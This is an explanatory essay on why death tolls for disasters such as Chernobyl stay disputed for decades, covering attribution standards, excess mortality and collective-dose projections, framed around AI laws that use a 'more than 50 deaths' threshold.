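# Disaster death tolls that stayed disputed for decades, and what they mean for AI laws that count deaths

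## Why some death tolls take decades to settle

The death toll of a disaster is the number of deaths that an authority, a court or a group of researchers attributes to it. After most accidents that number is settled within days. After some, chiefly releases of radiation or poison, people still dispute it decades later. Estimates for the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine range from about thirty deaths to hundreds of thousands. For the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, Chemistry World lists an official toll of 5,295 and a survivors' estimate of 22,872. Secrecy and politics explain part of such gaps, but even honest researchers with the same records would disagree about what counts as a death from the disaster. That disagreement now matters for AI regulation because California, New York and Illinois have laws on advanced AI that use death or serious injury to "more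 than 50 people" as a threshold.

### Why a gas leak is harder to count than a plane crash

On 29 January 2025 an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River in Washington. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the airliner carried 60 passengers and four crew and the helicopter three soldiers, 67 people in all. About a week later recovery teams had found every body and examiners had identified them all, according to *Unified Command Provides Situational Update on Recovery Efforts* (2025), a bulletin from the city's police department, MPDC. INTERPOL, the international police organisation, calls such an event a "closed" disaster, in which a passenger list usually exists and the work is to match bodies to names. In an "open" disaster, such as an earthquake or a flood, nobody knows at the start how many people have died. The count takes longer, but most of the bodies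 are still at the site, with injuries that show the cause of death.

When a cloud of gas or fallout spreads, nobody records who breathed it, and most victims have no injury that shows the cause. A few people die quickly, and there is rarely much argument about their deaths. Others develop lung disease or cancer years later, in a population where people regularly die of those diseases anyway.

Immediate deaths come within hours to weeks of an event, from its direct physical effects. Delayed deaths come months or decades later, from an illness or decline that the event caused or hastened. The gap between exposure and illness, called latency, can be very long. *The Chernobyl Accident 20 Years On* warns, based on experience from Japan after the atomic bombs, that many effects of whole-body radiation may not appear for decades.

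During that time, people also keep getting sick from ordinary causes. *Cancers after Chornobyl*, an overview of research in Ukraine, describes a group of people living in contaminated areas, who numbered 360,700 in 1986. The national registry recorded 26,979 cancers among them, and researchers found no overall excess of solid cancers. For thyroid cancer alone, they expected 347.5 cases between 1990 and 2016 and found 450. About a hundred extra cases can be clear in the thyroid count but undetectable in the total because chance can move a count up or down by roughly twice its square root. That is about 330 for the 26,979 cancers, but only about 37 for the 347.5 expected thyroid cancers.

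People may have fallen ill even when researchers find no excess. Parkin, Clayton and colleagues (1996), in *Childhood leukaemia in Europe after Chernobyl*, followed cancer registries across Europe to the end of 1991. They found a slight rise in childhood leukaemia, but it did not follow the pattern of the fallout, and they concluded that any change due to the accident remained undetectable against the usual rates. That result is consistent with either no effect or a small one. *The Chernobyl Accident 20 Years On* argues that when people say "no increase has been observed", there is often no adequate study.

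### Identified deaths and statistical deaths

If the expected figure is right, about 100 of the 450 thyroid cancer patients would not have had the disease without the accident, but nobody can tell from the totals which 100. The same problem arises with deaths, so there are two kinds of toll. One counts identified deaths, which are deaths of named people that someone attributes to the disaster. The other counts statistical deaths, which have occurred or will occur in a group according to a calculation that doesn't show whose deaths they are.

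Both kinds of death toll, counted and projected, appear in *Chernobyl* (2005), a press release from the World Health Organization and its partners. It puts the deaths directly attributed to radiation at fewer than 50 by mid-2005, and the deaths that could eventually follow at up to 4,000. The first figure counts identified people with medical records and the second is calculated for a population, so they are not a low and a high estimate of the same quantity. Müller, in *Attributing Health Effects and Inferring Risks at Low Doses*, makes a related distinction between a health effect, which has been observed, and a health risk, which is expected.

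People also react differently to the two kinds. Harry Otway and colleagues pointed out in 1988 that 50 additional cancer deaths may look trivial to experts used to hundreds of thousands of cancer deaths a year, while lay people picture 50 coffins (quoted in a student project at Bryn Mawr College).

Researchers can also estimate statistical deaths after a disaster by calculating excess mortality, which is the number of deaths observed in a population minus the number expected without the disaster. If 1,100 people died in a county last year and 1,000 would have died anyway, the excess is 100. The observed number comes from a register, but researchers have to model how many people would have died without the disaster, usually from earlier years or similar places.

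*A Framework for Assessing Mortality and Morbidity After Large-Scale Disasters* (2020), from the US National Academies, a scientific advisory body, recommends using both counts of individual cases and estimates for whole populations. Its committee thought the public was inclined to trust the counts too much. A count is a single number with no margin of error, so it looks exact, but it tends to be low because certifiers miss cases or lack the evidence to include them. Population estimates include more of the deaths, but they arrive later and depend on stronger assumptions.

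### The four choices behind every toll

Attribution is the judgement, by a given standard of proof, that the disaster caused a death. Anyone who publishes a toll has made that judgement many times and has decided, openly or not, who counts as exposed, up to what date deaths count, which causes of death count, and what standard of proof applies.

A disaster's estimated death toll depends partly on which exposed people researchers include. Rescue workers at a burning reactor are a small group with high doses, so any effect among them should be fairly easy to see. Counting everybody under the fallout adds millions of people with tiny doses. Sweden received about 5 percent of the radioactive caesium-137 that Chernobyl released, and *Cancer incidence in northern Sweden before and after the Chernobyl nuclear power* reports a dispute over whether anyone could detect the resulting cancers at all,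 since other causes of cancer so outweigh doses that low. Including these people can still change the toll, because a risk of one in 100,000, which is far too small to notice in any town, amounts to 1,000 deaths across 100 million people.

The counting window is the period after a disaster within which a death must occur to be counted. Most researchers keep it short. Saulnier, Green and colleagues, in *Disaster Risk Reduction*, reviewed 27 studies of deaths from storms and floods and found that 19 used data only from the first month, although deaths from disrupted care or lasting stress may come months or years later. The National Academies would count deaths from disaster injuries no matter how many years later they occur, but found too little research to say how long authorities should track deaths in general.

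A longer window is not always better, though. Everyone alive on the day of the disaster would eventually have died without it, so a researcher who followed them all until the last one died would find no excess deaths. Excess mortality therefore measures deaths that came early, and the result depends on when the researcher stops counting.

Death tolls also depend on which causes of death are counted. *A Reference Guide for Certification of Deaths* (2017), published by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) for the doctors and coroners who fill in death certificates, separates deaths directly related to a disaster from indirectly related ones. Direct deaths result from the disaster's physical forces, such as a collapsing building or radiation. Indirect deaths result from the unsafe conditions around it. The guide gives the example of a person who runs a generator indoors during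 a blackout after a storm and dies of carbon monoxide poisoning. A heart attack brought on by the stress of losing a home can also qualify. The international definition in the Sendai Framework, a 2015 United Nations agreement on reducing disaster risk, is narrower. It covers only people who died during the disaster or directly after it, as a direct result. Saulnier and colleagues accept that these deaths are easier to attribute and report, but expect the definition to miss many indirect deaths, especially in long disasters such as droughts.

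The standard of proof is the least visible of the four. The strictest standard requires a pathologist to find the poison in the body. CDC (2026) uses a looser test: "But for the hurricane, would the person have died when they did?" The National Academies propose a still looser class of "partially attributable" deaths, in which the disaster more likely than not played a part but nobody can prove it. An excess-mortality estimate requires no proof about any individual. Some deaths are excluded before anyone weighs the evidence because, as CDC warns, official statistics omit a death if the certifier leaves the disaster off the certificate.

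A standard of proof designed for individuals can produce a badly wrong count when applied to a group. Of the 450 thyroid cancers in Ukraine, about 102, or 23 percent, were in excess of the number expected without the accident. If each patient's cancer had a 23 percent chance of being due to the accident, none would meet a "more likely than not" standard. A tribunal that used this standard, and had no other evidence about the patients, would recognise none of the 450 cases, even though the same figures imply that the accident caused about 100 of them.

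### One town, three tolls

Suppose that a chemical plant at the edge of a town of 10,000 people leaks gas one night. Three teams count the dead.

| Toll | Who counts as exposed | Until when | Which causes | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Anyone in the town | One month | Gas poisoning | Autopsy of a named person |
| 40 | The 2,000 people who live downwind | Five years | Gas poisoning and lung disease | Autopsy for the poisonings, excess over the ordinary rate for lung disease |
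| 120 | All 10,000 people | Twenty years | Every cause | Excess over the ordinary rate |

The coroner counts people who died within a month and whose autopsies showed gas poisoning. There are 3, all from the district downwind.

A public health team studies that district, where lung disease normally kills 3 people a year, so the team expects 15 such deaths over five years. It finds 52, not including the three poisonings the coroner counted. The excess is 52 − 15 = 37, and adding the three poisonings brings the total to 40.

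A university group counts deaths from every cause across the whole town. One person in a hundred dies in an ordinary year, and newcomers and births keep the population steady, so the group expects 100 deaths a year, or 2,000 over twenty years. The register lists 2,120, which is 120 more than expected. That excess includes the 40 deaths downwind. The other 80 might be due to heart attacks, later lung disease, deaths in other districts or chance.

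These tolls were all counted correctly, and others are defensible too. Suppose a compensation board takes the public health team's 52 lung deaths and recognises a death if the gas more likely than not caused it. Since 37 of the 52 are excess, the probability that the gas caused any one of them is about 71 percent, so the board recognises all 52 unless the medical files distinguish some patients from the rest. With the three poisonings, its toll is 55. This toll is based on the same people, dates and causes as the toll of 40, and differs only in the standard of proof.

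The excess of 120 deaths is also uncertain. By the usual 95 percent range, chance can shift a total of 2,120 deaths by about 90 either way, so the excess could be anywhere from 30 to 210. The expected number may be wrong too. If the town normally had 104 deaths a year, the group should have expected 2,080, and the excess falls from 120 to 40.

Death tolls can also be uncertain when the deaths are recent and the cause is familiar. Montréal was under a heat alert for eight days in the summer of 2018, and 353 people died in the city during it. *Improving attribution of extreme heat deaths through interagency cooperation* compares three ways of finding the heat deaths among them. Death records gave heat as the underlying cause for 36. The second method compared the total with the 304 deaths expected, which gave an estimate of 49 excess deaths, and then used an algorithm to pick out which deaths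 those probably were. For the third, public health staff filled in a detailed form for 328 of the deaths and judged 58 to be confirmed or probable heat deaths. Together the three methods identified 102 people, only 32 of whom were identified by more than one method. The count for the same city and the same eight days can therefore be above or below 50, depending on the method.

If a law applies only when an event kills more than 50 people, someone has to decide whether the toll passed 50. Epidemiologists may be able to offer only a range that includes 50, such as the invented town's 30 to 210. Waiting for better data may not help, because part of the disagreement is over definitions. No one method suits every disaster, and the National Academies observe that this already exposes death counts to manipulation and confusion. A legal threshold gives the parties another reason to dispute the method.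 In the invented town, a company's lawyers could cite the public health team's count of 40, while the state's lawyers could cite the compensation board's count of 55, even though both counts come from the same death certificates.

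## Deaths traced to named people at Chernobyl

The strictest death toll for Chernobyl counts only the deaths of named people. About thirty of these deaths are hardly in dispute. Whether the toll is below or above 50 depends on how one classifies a few dozen other people who died years later.

### Radiation sickness

About 600 people, including plant staff and firefighters, worked at the reactor site during the first day. Some absorbed enough radiation to develop acute radiation syndrome, in which a large dose over a short time damages the bone marrow that makes blood cells. Doctors measure these doses in grays, a unit of radiation energy absorbed per kilogram of tissue. *Chernobyl Accident 1986*, a page from the World Nuclear Association, the nuclear industry's trade body, puts the threshold for the illness at 0.7 grays. A dose of 4 to 5 grays would kill half of those exposed.

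Radiation sickness is unusually easy to attribute to its cause. In *Health effects due to radiation from the Chernobyl accident* (2011), UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, bases attribution on a suspected dose above a threshold, usually a gray or more, followed by specific findings in a particular order. The marrow makes too few blood cells, the patient develops infections and bleeding, and many blood cells have damaged chromosomes. Few other illnesses produce that combination. The committee calls such effects deterministic because anyone who receives several grays at once will have them.

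Doctors examined 237 emergency workers for radiation sickness and confirmed it in 134 of them, including 104 within several days. Of those 134 patients, 28 died within four months, and UNSCEAR has essentially no doubt that radiation killed them. Radiation burns to the skin contributed heavily to at least 19 of the deaths. Thirteen patients received bone-marrow transplants and 12 of them died, three partly because the transplant was inappropriate. UNSCEAR still counts those three as radiation deaths, which seems right, since nobody would have given them transplants if they had not been irradiated.

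Two other workers died of injuries from the explosion, so the usual figure for immediate deaths is 30. World Nuclear Association also mentions a person who reportedly died of a coronary thrombosis at the time, which would make 31. In *Chernobyl at 40 years* (2026), Robert Gale, a blood specialist who helped treat the victims, counts 29 deaths from radiation and three from the explosion, for a total of 32. None of these totals is close to 50.

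### Survivors who died later

Another 19 of the radiation sickness patients died between 1987 and 2006, and UNSCEAR lists the causes. Seven died of non-cancerous diseases of the internal organs, including two of tuberculosis and two of cirrhosis of the liver. Six died of sudden cardiac arrest, five of cancer and one of trauma.

UNSCEAR is less confident that radiation caused any of these deaths than it is about the first 28. It concludes that they were "usually not associated with radiation exposure", which allows for a few that were. The five cancer deaths are the most likely exceptions, since the committee found an increase in blood cancers among the survivors. It attributes the rise in other diseases mostly to ageing and other ordinary causes. Radiation is perhaps harder to rule out for tuberculosis than it seems, because the survivors' immune systems took several years to recover fully.

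When UNSCEAR wrote its review, a clinic in Moscow was still following 10 of the survivors and a centre in Kyiv was following 59, but the two used different diagnostic criteria and covered different periods. Because there were so few patients and no proper statistical analysis, UNSCEAR thought it generally impossible to infer trends in their death rates.

### Thyroid cancer

Doctors can't tell a tumour caused by radiation from any other tumour, so they can't attribute an individual patient's cancer to radiation. They can attribute a rise in cancers across a group to it, especially if people with higher doses have more cancer. Thyroid cancer in young children comes closest to an exception.

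The reactor released iodine-131, which fell on pasture and passed into cows' milk. The thyroid gland collects iodine, and children received higher doses than adults because their thyroids are smaller and they drank more milk. Normally, two to four children in every million under the age of ten develop thyroid cancer each year. UNSCEAR's *Evaluation of data on thyroid cancer* (2018) reported that the rate among Belarusian children of that age was about ten times higher in 1991–1995 than in other five-year periods. Children born after 1986 had no such increase. The iodine had gone by then, because it loses half its radioactivity every eight days.

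If a disease becomes ten times as common, nine cases in ten are extra. An eight-year-old in Belarus with thyroid cancer in 1993 therefore very probably had it because of the accident. Timing and age can also make radiation an unlikely cause. Fallout almost certainly did not cause thyroid cancer in an adult who developed it a few months after the accident, because the adult thyroid is resistant to radiation and the tumour appeared too soon.

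The case that radiation caused a particular thyroid cancer gets weaker as the exposed children grow up, because the disease is more common in adults. Doctors also find more cases when they screen for it. UNSCEAR describes about 12,500 Ukrainians who were exposed as children or adolescents and screened repeatedly with ultrasound. Their rate of thyroid cancer was about 100 per 100,000 a year, compared with about 3 among Ukrainians of the same age. Their average radiation dose would have only roughly doubled the rate, so most of the gap must come from screening.

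Whether radiation caused most of the thyroid cancers in the exposed population depends on which years and ages are counted. The Chernobyl Forum, the UN-led group behind the 2005 press release, was "reasonably certain" that radiation caused most of the roughly 4,000 cases diagnosed from 1992 to 2000, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Consequences for health*. By 2015 the number of cases had passed 19,000 among people who were under 18 at the time of the accident. UNSCEAR estimates that radiation caused about a quarter of the cases among those who had not left the affected regions, with a range of at least 7 to 50 percent.

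The share of cancers attributed to radiation depends heavily on age at the time of the accident. In a Russian study that UNSCEAR reviewed, researchers attributed 60.5 percent of the cancers to radiation among people who had been 4 or younger, 30 percent among those aged 4 to 9, and 2.6 percent among those aged 10 to 17. Across all 316 cases, about 79 were attributed to radiation, again a quarter.

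### The probability that radiation caused one person's cancer

Researchers can give a patient a probability of causation. They start from the excess relative risk (ERR), which is the extra risk from the exposure divided by the risk the person would have had anyway. An ERR of 1 means that the exposure doubled the risk. The formula is:

probability of causation = ERR / (1 + ERR)

The 1 stands for the ordinary risk, so the result is the share of the total risk that the exposure added.

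Suppose a girl lived in a contaminated area in 1986, stayed there, and developed thyroid cancer in 2003. UNSCEAR puts the average thyroid dose for such children and adolescents at 0.17 grays and the excess relative risk (ERR) in those years at about 2 per gray. If she received the average dose, her ERR is 0.17 × 2 = 0.34, and the probability of causation is 0.34 / 1.34, or about 25 percent. For every 100 such cancers that would have happened anyway, radiation added 34, so it accounts for 34 out of 134. Evacuated children had received more, 0.9 grays on average, which gives an ERR of 1.8 and a probability of about 64 percent.

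A tribunal that asked whether radiation "more likely than not" caused the cancer would accept the average evacuee's claim and reject that of the girl who stayed. The dividing line is an ERR of 1, which in this example means a dose of 0.5 grays, known as the doubling dose. The doubling dose depends on which study is used. *Radiation Exposure to the Thyroid After the Chernobyl Accident* (Drozdovitch, 2021) cites estimates of the excess risk per gray from 1.36 to 8.4. (These are estimates of excess odds, which are almost the same as excess risk for a rare disease.) The probability that radiation caused the girl's cancer is 19 percent with the lowest estimate and 59 percent with the highest. Her dose would also be uncertain. If nobody measured her thyroid in the spring of 1986, researchers have to reconstruct the dose from fallout data and from what people remember about the milk they drank.

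For most other cancers the probabilities are much lower, because the diseases are common and the doses were mostly small. Nuclear Engineering International reports that radiation may have caused about 230 deaths among 61,000 Russian clean-up workers between 1991 and 1998, through cancer, leukaemia and circulatory disease. That was about 5 percent of the group's deaths. As with the extra thyroid cancers in Ukraine, nobody can say which deaths those were, so a list of identified deaths would include none of them. The estimate may also be wrong. UNSCEAR calls the evidence on solid cancers among clean-up workers mixed and wants more evidence on circulatory disease.

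Scientists are looking for a biological marker that would make such probabilities unnecessary. One candidate is unusually high activity of the gene CLIP2, which researchers found in thyroid cancers linked to radiation in patients under 20. UNSCEAR wants independent confirmation before anyone relies on it.

### Why the formula can be too low

The formula counts extra cases, but radiation can contribute to a cancer without adding an extra case. Suppose 100 people in an exposed group have cancer by age 60, and 80 of them would have had it by then anyway. The formula gives a probability of 20 percent. But radiation may also have sped up the disease in some of the 80, so that a cancer that would have appeared at 58 appeared at 50. If it sped up all 80, it contributed to all 100 cases, even though the total at age 60 would be the same.

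*Estimability and estimation of excess and etiologic fractions* (Robins and Greenland, 1989) therefore separates the excess fraction, the proportional increase in cases, from the etiologic fraction, the share of cases that the exposure caused. The formula gives the excess fraction. Greenland and Robins showed in an earlier paper that the excess fraction can be much smaller than the etiologic fraction. Greenland complains in *Relation of probability of causation to relative risk and doubling dose* (1999) that experts commonly present one as the other in court, and that precedents and legislation now contain the same mistake.

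This matters because the law usually counts hastening an outcome as causing it. *Causal inference based on counterfactuals* describes the courts' test as whether, without the exposure, the outcome would have happened later or not at all. CDC's test for hurricane deaths is similar. By the courts' test, the girl's 25 percent is closer to a minimum than to a best estimate, assuming that radiation did not delay cancer in anyone.

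The gap between the true probability and the formula's lower result depends on biology. *ProZES*, a paper on software for estimating radiation's share in a cancer, accepts the objection. The share should be close to the true probability if radiation mainly turns healthy cells into pre-malignant ones, but it may be too low if radiation mainly speeds up the growth of cells that are already abnormal. Epidemiological studies alone can't determine the true probability. Schachtman Law, a legal blog, replies that such objections may be true but that the burden of proof remains on the proponent. That may be a sensible rule for a trial, but it doesn't make the formula's result correct.

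### Below 50 or above it

Few thyroid cancer patients die of the disease, so thousands of cases add only a handful of deaths to the list. The UN press release of September 2005 lists nine, all children. According to Nuclear Engineering International, eight were in Belarus and one was in Russia. Another six young patients in Belarus died of other causes. The magazine's summary has no figure for Ukraine, where doctors diagnosed about 60 percent of the cases up to 2015, so the count of nine may be incomplete.

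UNSCEAR later reported 15 deaths by 2005 among more than 6,000 cases of thyroid cancer. It attributes "a substantial fraction" of those cases to radiation, but the 15 deaths include all fatal cases, so some of those patients probably would have had the disease anyway. If radiation caused a quarter of the fatal cases, the share the committee estimated in 2018 for all cases, it caused about four of the deaths. The number could well be higher, because radiation's share was larger in the early years. Gale gives fewer than ten deaths among about 7,000 excess cases and cites no source. A cumulative death toll can't fall, so he must be using a different definition or different data from UNSCEAR, or one of them is wrong.

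WHO and its partners gave two inconsistent totals in their 2005 press release. Near the top, they reported fewer than 50 deaths, almost all among rescue workers, some of whom died as late as 2004. Further down, while explaining their projection of 4,000 deaths, they counted "some 50 emergency workers who died of acute radiation syndrome" and nine children, or about 59 people in total.

Nuclear Engineering International gives the exact number behind "some 50" as 47, counting the 28 workers who died in 1986 and the 19 who died later of various causes. The release was therefore wrong to attribute all of these deaths to radiation sickness. Adding the nine children brings the total to 56. The "fewer than 50" is probably the same 47 without the children, although "almost all" suggests that somebody meant to include a few people who were not rescue workers. So nineteen years after the accident,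 even the strictest kind of count ranged from below 50 to above it.

The table shows how the total changes with the groups one includes.

| Radiation sickness, 1986 | Explosion injuries | Survivors who died later | Thyroid cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| 28 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 28 | 2 | 0 | 15 | 45 |
| 28 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 47 |
| 28 | 2 | 5 (cancer only) | 15 | 50 |
| 28 | 0 | 19 | 9 | 56 |
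| 28 | 2 | 19 | 15 | 64 |

The totals above 50 all include survivors who died of cirrhosis, trauma and other conditions that UNSCEAR mostly does not attribute to radiation. A total in the forties or below is therefore better supported, but still uncertain. Adding the five survivors who died of cancer to the 45 gives exactly 50, one death short of meeting a law that requires "more than 50".

The scale of the accident was clear much sooner from injuries than from deaths. Within several days, doctors had confirmed radiation sickness in 104 people. The final number would exceed a threshold of 50 whether it was 134 or 237, the number of people they first examined. Many of the survivors had lasting harm, including cataracts and skin ulcers, and one lost a leg. The AI laws count serious injuries as well as deaths, so an accident with the same early casualties would presumably pass their threshold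 within days. But counting injuries gives a fast result only if doctors can recognise them quickly and link them to the event. The thyroid cancers were far more numerous, but they began to appear about five years after the accident, and doctors still can't say for certain which of them it caused.

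## Deaths projected from radiation dose at Chernobyl

Doctors can't tell which cancers the radiation caused, so researchers have to calculate a full toll for Chernobyl. They estimate how much radiation each person received, add the doses together and multiply the total by a risk factor, which is the expected number of deaths per unit of dose. The results are statistical deaths, many of them projected to occur decades after the calculation. Published totals range from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands. Much of that range comes from choices about whom to include, which dose estimates to trust and which risk factor to apply.

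### From fallout to a number of deaths

The calculation starts with radiation doses, which researchers give in sieverts, a unit that adjusts the gray for the damage done by different kinds of radiation. For the gamma and beta radiation relevant here, one sievert equals one gray. Most doses were small enough to give in millisieverts, or thousandths of a sievert. For comparison, *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe* (Cardis, Krewski and colleagues, 2006) puts the average European's dose from natural sources such as cosmic rays at about 1 millisievert a year.

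Many clean-up workers have official dose records. For everyone else, researchers use measurements of soil, food and people to estimate how much radiation came from the ground and how much from eating contaminated food. *Radiation exposure to the population of Europe following the Chernobyl accident* does this for 40 countries, using published data and figures from local experts. The average thyroid dose of a one-year-old ranged from about 0.01 milligrays in Portugal to 750 in the Gomel region of Belarus.

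Collective dose is the sum of everyone's doses, measured in person-sieverts. A thousand people who receive 10 millisieverts each have a collective dose of 10 person-sieverts, and so do 10,000 people who receive 1 millisievert each. UNSCEAR's *Sources and Effects of Ionizing Radiation* (2011), the volume that contains its Chernobyl review, gives 61,200 person-sieverts for 530,000 clean-up workers, who averaged 117 millisieverts. The 500 million Europeans outside Belarus, Russia and Ukraine averaged 0.3 millisieverts, but their collective dose was 130,000 person-sieverts, more than twice that of the workers.

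The last input is the risk of cancer death per sievert, which is estimated mainly from data on survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. *How Many Cancers Did Chernobyl Really Cause?* (Lisbeth Gronlund, 2011) uses the estimate from BEIR VII, a committee of the US National Academies that reviewed radiation risks in 2006. That estimate is 0.057 cancer deaths per person-sievert, or 5.7 percent, with a 95 percent range from 2.65 to 12.2 percent.

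The bomb survivors received their dose in an instant, whereas most people around Chernobyl received theirs over years, so applying the survivors' risk to Chernobyl requires some judgement. If the body copes better with slow exposure, the risk per sievert should be lower. Jim Green, editor of Nuclear Monitor, a magazine critical of nuclear power, explains the usual adjustment in *The Chernobyl death toll* (2014). It halves the risk from 10 percent per sievert to 5 percent to allow for a weaker effect at low doses or low dose rates.

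Green takes a worldwide collective dose of 600,000 person-sieverts over 50 years from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body. The calculation is then:

600,000 person-sieverts × 0.05 deaths per person-sievert = 30,000 deaths

600,000 person-sieverts × 0.10 deaths per person-sievert = 60,000 deaths

Halving the risk for slow exposure therefore lowers the projection by 30,000 deaths. The choice of countries to count matters about as much. *The Other Report on Chernobyl (TORCH)* (2006), by the British radiation scientists Ian Fairlie and David Sumner, divides the 600,000 person-sieverts among Belarus, Ukraine and Russia (36 percent), the rest of Europe (53 percent) and the rest of the world (11 percent), so counting only the three most contaminated countries leaves out almost two-thirds of the projected deaths.

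### From 4,000 deaths to 93,000

The best-known projection is the Chernobyl Forum's "up to 4,000", which WHO and its partners announced in a 2005 press release. It covers about 600,000 people: 200,000 emergency workers from 1986 and 1987, 116,000 evacuees and 270,000 residents of the most contaminated areas. The workers account for about 2,200 of the projected deaths. The press release attributes 3,940 of the deaths to radiation-induced cancer and leukaemia. This figure is probably the round 4,000 minus the 59 or so known deaths, rather than a more precise estimate.

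The risk factor can be calculated from a table by Cardis and colleagues. The 600,000 people had an average dose of 66 millisieverts, or a collective dose of about 40,000 person-sieverts. Dividing the 4,000 projected deaths by that collective dose gives a risk of 10 percent per sievert, with no reduction for slow exposure.

Adding the residents of less contaminated areas brings the population to about 6 million and the projection to 9,000 deaths. The average dose falls to 14 millisieverts, but the collective dose doubles to 84,000 person-sieverts. Both projections come from the same 1996 calculation, and *The Other Report on Chernobyl (TORCH)* calls the 4,000 headline misleading for that reason. The criticism is fair, because the press release opens by saying that up to 4,000 people could die of radiation from the accident and explains only further down that this means the most exposed groups.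 The Forum did have a reason for treating the others separately, since its experts called projections for the 5 million people with lower doses "more speculative" in a passage that Gronlund quotes.

In 2006 Cardis and colleagues extended the calculation to 570 million people in 40 European countries and projected about 16,000 deaths by 2065. Their 95 percent uncertainty interval is 6,700 to 38,000. At least half of the projected non-thyroid cancers are in Belarus, Ukraine and the most contaminated parts of Russia.

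The projections of 4,000, 9,000 and 16,000 deaths cover progressively larger populations, and the largest also uses a lower risk factor. The average European dose of 0.5 millisieverts makes a collective dose of about 285,000 person-sieverts. Sixteen thousand deaths from that dose implies a risk of 5.6 percent per sievert, or a little under 5 percent if one includes the dose still to come after 2005. The two smaller totals use roughly twice that factor. At 10 percent per sievert, the European projection would have been about 29,000 deaths, and at 5.6 percent the projection of 4,000 would have been about 2,200.

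Gronlund says the estimate of 16,000 deaths also leaves out the clean-up workers. Applying her 5.7 percent risk factor to UNSCEAR's collective dose for the workers would add about 3,500 deaths.

Gronlund projects 27,000 deaths, not counting thyroid cancer, with a range of 12,000 to 57,000. She used UNSCEAR's newer estimates for Europe and added 25 percent for the dose that people would receive after 2005, which gave 156,000 person-sieverts for the three republics and 163,000 for the rest of Europe. UNSCEAR's review has no estimate for other continents, so she took 64,000 from a 1988 UNSCEAR report. Her total is 465,000. The remaining 82,000 or so matches UNSCEAR's dose for workers and evacuees with the same 25 percent added. If she calculated it that way, it is slightly too high, because the workers had received nearly all of their dose by 1990. Correcting this would lower her projection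 by about 900 deaths, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

Fairlie and Sumner's range of 30,000 to 60,000 deaths comes from the worldwide calculation above, using both risk factors. Fairlie updated the report in 2016. According to The Ecologist's *It's not over yet! 40,000 more cancer deaths predicted in Chernobyl aftermath*, the new version multiplies 400,000 person-sieverts by a risk of 10 percent per sievert to get 40,000 cancer deaths. That total covers only Europe, so it isn't simply a revision of the worldwide range.

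Projections made with the same method can differ by a factor of about four. In *The Chernobyl Accident 20 Years On*, Keith Baverstock and Dillwyn Williams derived about 60,000 deaths from an older UNSCEAR estimate of collective dose. They noted that the newer projection of 16,000 used less than half that dose. The newer projection also used a lower risk factor, which accounts for most of the remaining difference.

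Greenpeace's projection of 93,000 deaths used national cancer statistics from Belarus, according to its own description, which Green quotes. Green nevertheless lists it among projections based on collective dose. Deriving 93,000 deaths from 600,000 person-sieverts would require a risk of 15.5 percent per sievert, which is above BEIR VII's range. Cancer rates in Belarus rose after the accident, but Cardis and colleagues found that rates of cancers other than thyroid cancer were rising throughout Europe before 1986, and that the stronger increase in the contaminated regions seemed to be due mainly to better registration and diagnosis. A projection that attributes such a rise to radiation will be too high. A far higher published total, 985,000, also rests on such statistics, not on doses.

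### The projections of August 1986

Experts made the first of these calculations four months after the accident, at an IAEA conference in Vienna. The Soviet delegation had estimated doses for 135,000 evacuees and for about 75 million people in the affected regions. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Long-Term Chernobyl Toll Estimated at 24,000*, Morris Rosen of the IAEA and Dan Beninson, chairman of the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which sets radiation safety standards, used these doses to estimate deaths. They assumed one death for every 10,000 man-rems, an older unit, which is equivalent to a 1 percent risk of death per sievert.

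The evacuees' dose implied 160 deaths, radiation from the ground and surroundings implied 2,900 among the 75 million, and caesium in food implied another 21,000, for a total of about 24,000 over 70 years. Rosen added that nobody would be able to measure the increase, because the Soviets expected 9.5 million people in the same population to die of cancer anyway.

Two days later the estimate was down to 5,000. Western scientists had questioned the dose from food and learned that the Soviets had made the most cautious assumption at every point. Beninson thought the result was about ten times too high, which cut the 21,000 deaths projected from food to roughly 2,000. Adding the other 3,000 deaths gives the 5,000 in the Los Angeles Times' *Estimate of Post-Chernobyl Cancer Toll Lowered*. Another newspaper report, *Western experts rule out N-accident*, puts the new prediction at some 2,000, probably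 because it covers only deaths from the food dose. Beninson told reporters that "this is all nonsense, a numbers game".

The dose estimate and the risk factor have both changed since then. The revised Soviet dose was about 516,000 person-sieverts, and Gronlund's lifetime figure for the three republics, based on UNSCEAR's later estimates, is less than a third of that. The risk factor has risen from 1 percent to at least 5 percent. These changes partly cancel out, so the same calculation with Gronlund's figures gives about 9,000 deaths.

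Agreement between the old and new totals is weak evidence for either. Mikhail Balonov, the Chernobyl Forum's scientific secretary, said in WHO's press release that 4,000 was not far from what Soviet scientists had estimated in 1986. If he meant the estimate of 5,000, the two figures are close by coincidence, because the older one applied a risk of 1 percent to 75 million people and the newer one applied 10 percent to 600,000.

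Estimates can also go wrong when they combine an old input with a new one. Pflugbeil (2006) multiplied the original Soviet dose, 2.4 million person-sieverts, by 11 percent per sievert and got 264,660 deaths. The risk factor is defensible, although at the high end, but the dose is the maximum that experts in Vienna had judged unrealistic within days.

| Projection | People counted | Until when | Collective dose (person-sieverts) | Deaths per person-sievert | Projected deaths |
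|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vienna, first estimate, 1986 | 75 million in the Soviet Union | 70 years | 2.4 million | 1% | 24,000 |
| Vienna, revised, 1986 | The same | 70 years | 516,000 | 1% | 5,000 |
| Chernobyl Forum | 600,000 most exposed | Their lifetimes | 40,000 | 10% | 4,000 |
| Chernobyl Forum, wider group | 6 million in the three republics | Their lifetimes | 84,000 | 11% | 9,000 |
| Cardis and colleagues | 570 million in Europe | 2065 | 285,000 by 2005 | 5–6% | 16,000 |
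| Gronlund | Worldwide | Lifetime dose | 465,000 | 5.7% | 27,000 |
| TORCH, 2006 | Worldwide | 50 years of dose | 600,000 | 5–10% | 30,000–60,000 |
| TORCH, 2016 | Europe | 50 years | 400,000 | 10% | 40,000 |
| Greenpeace, 2006 | Europe | Not specified | Not used | Not used | 93,000 |

The factors for the Chernobyl Forum and for Cardis and colleagues are deaths divided by dose. Both groups made their projections with more detailed models, which had separate risks by age, sex and type of cancer.

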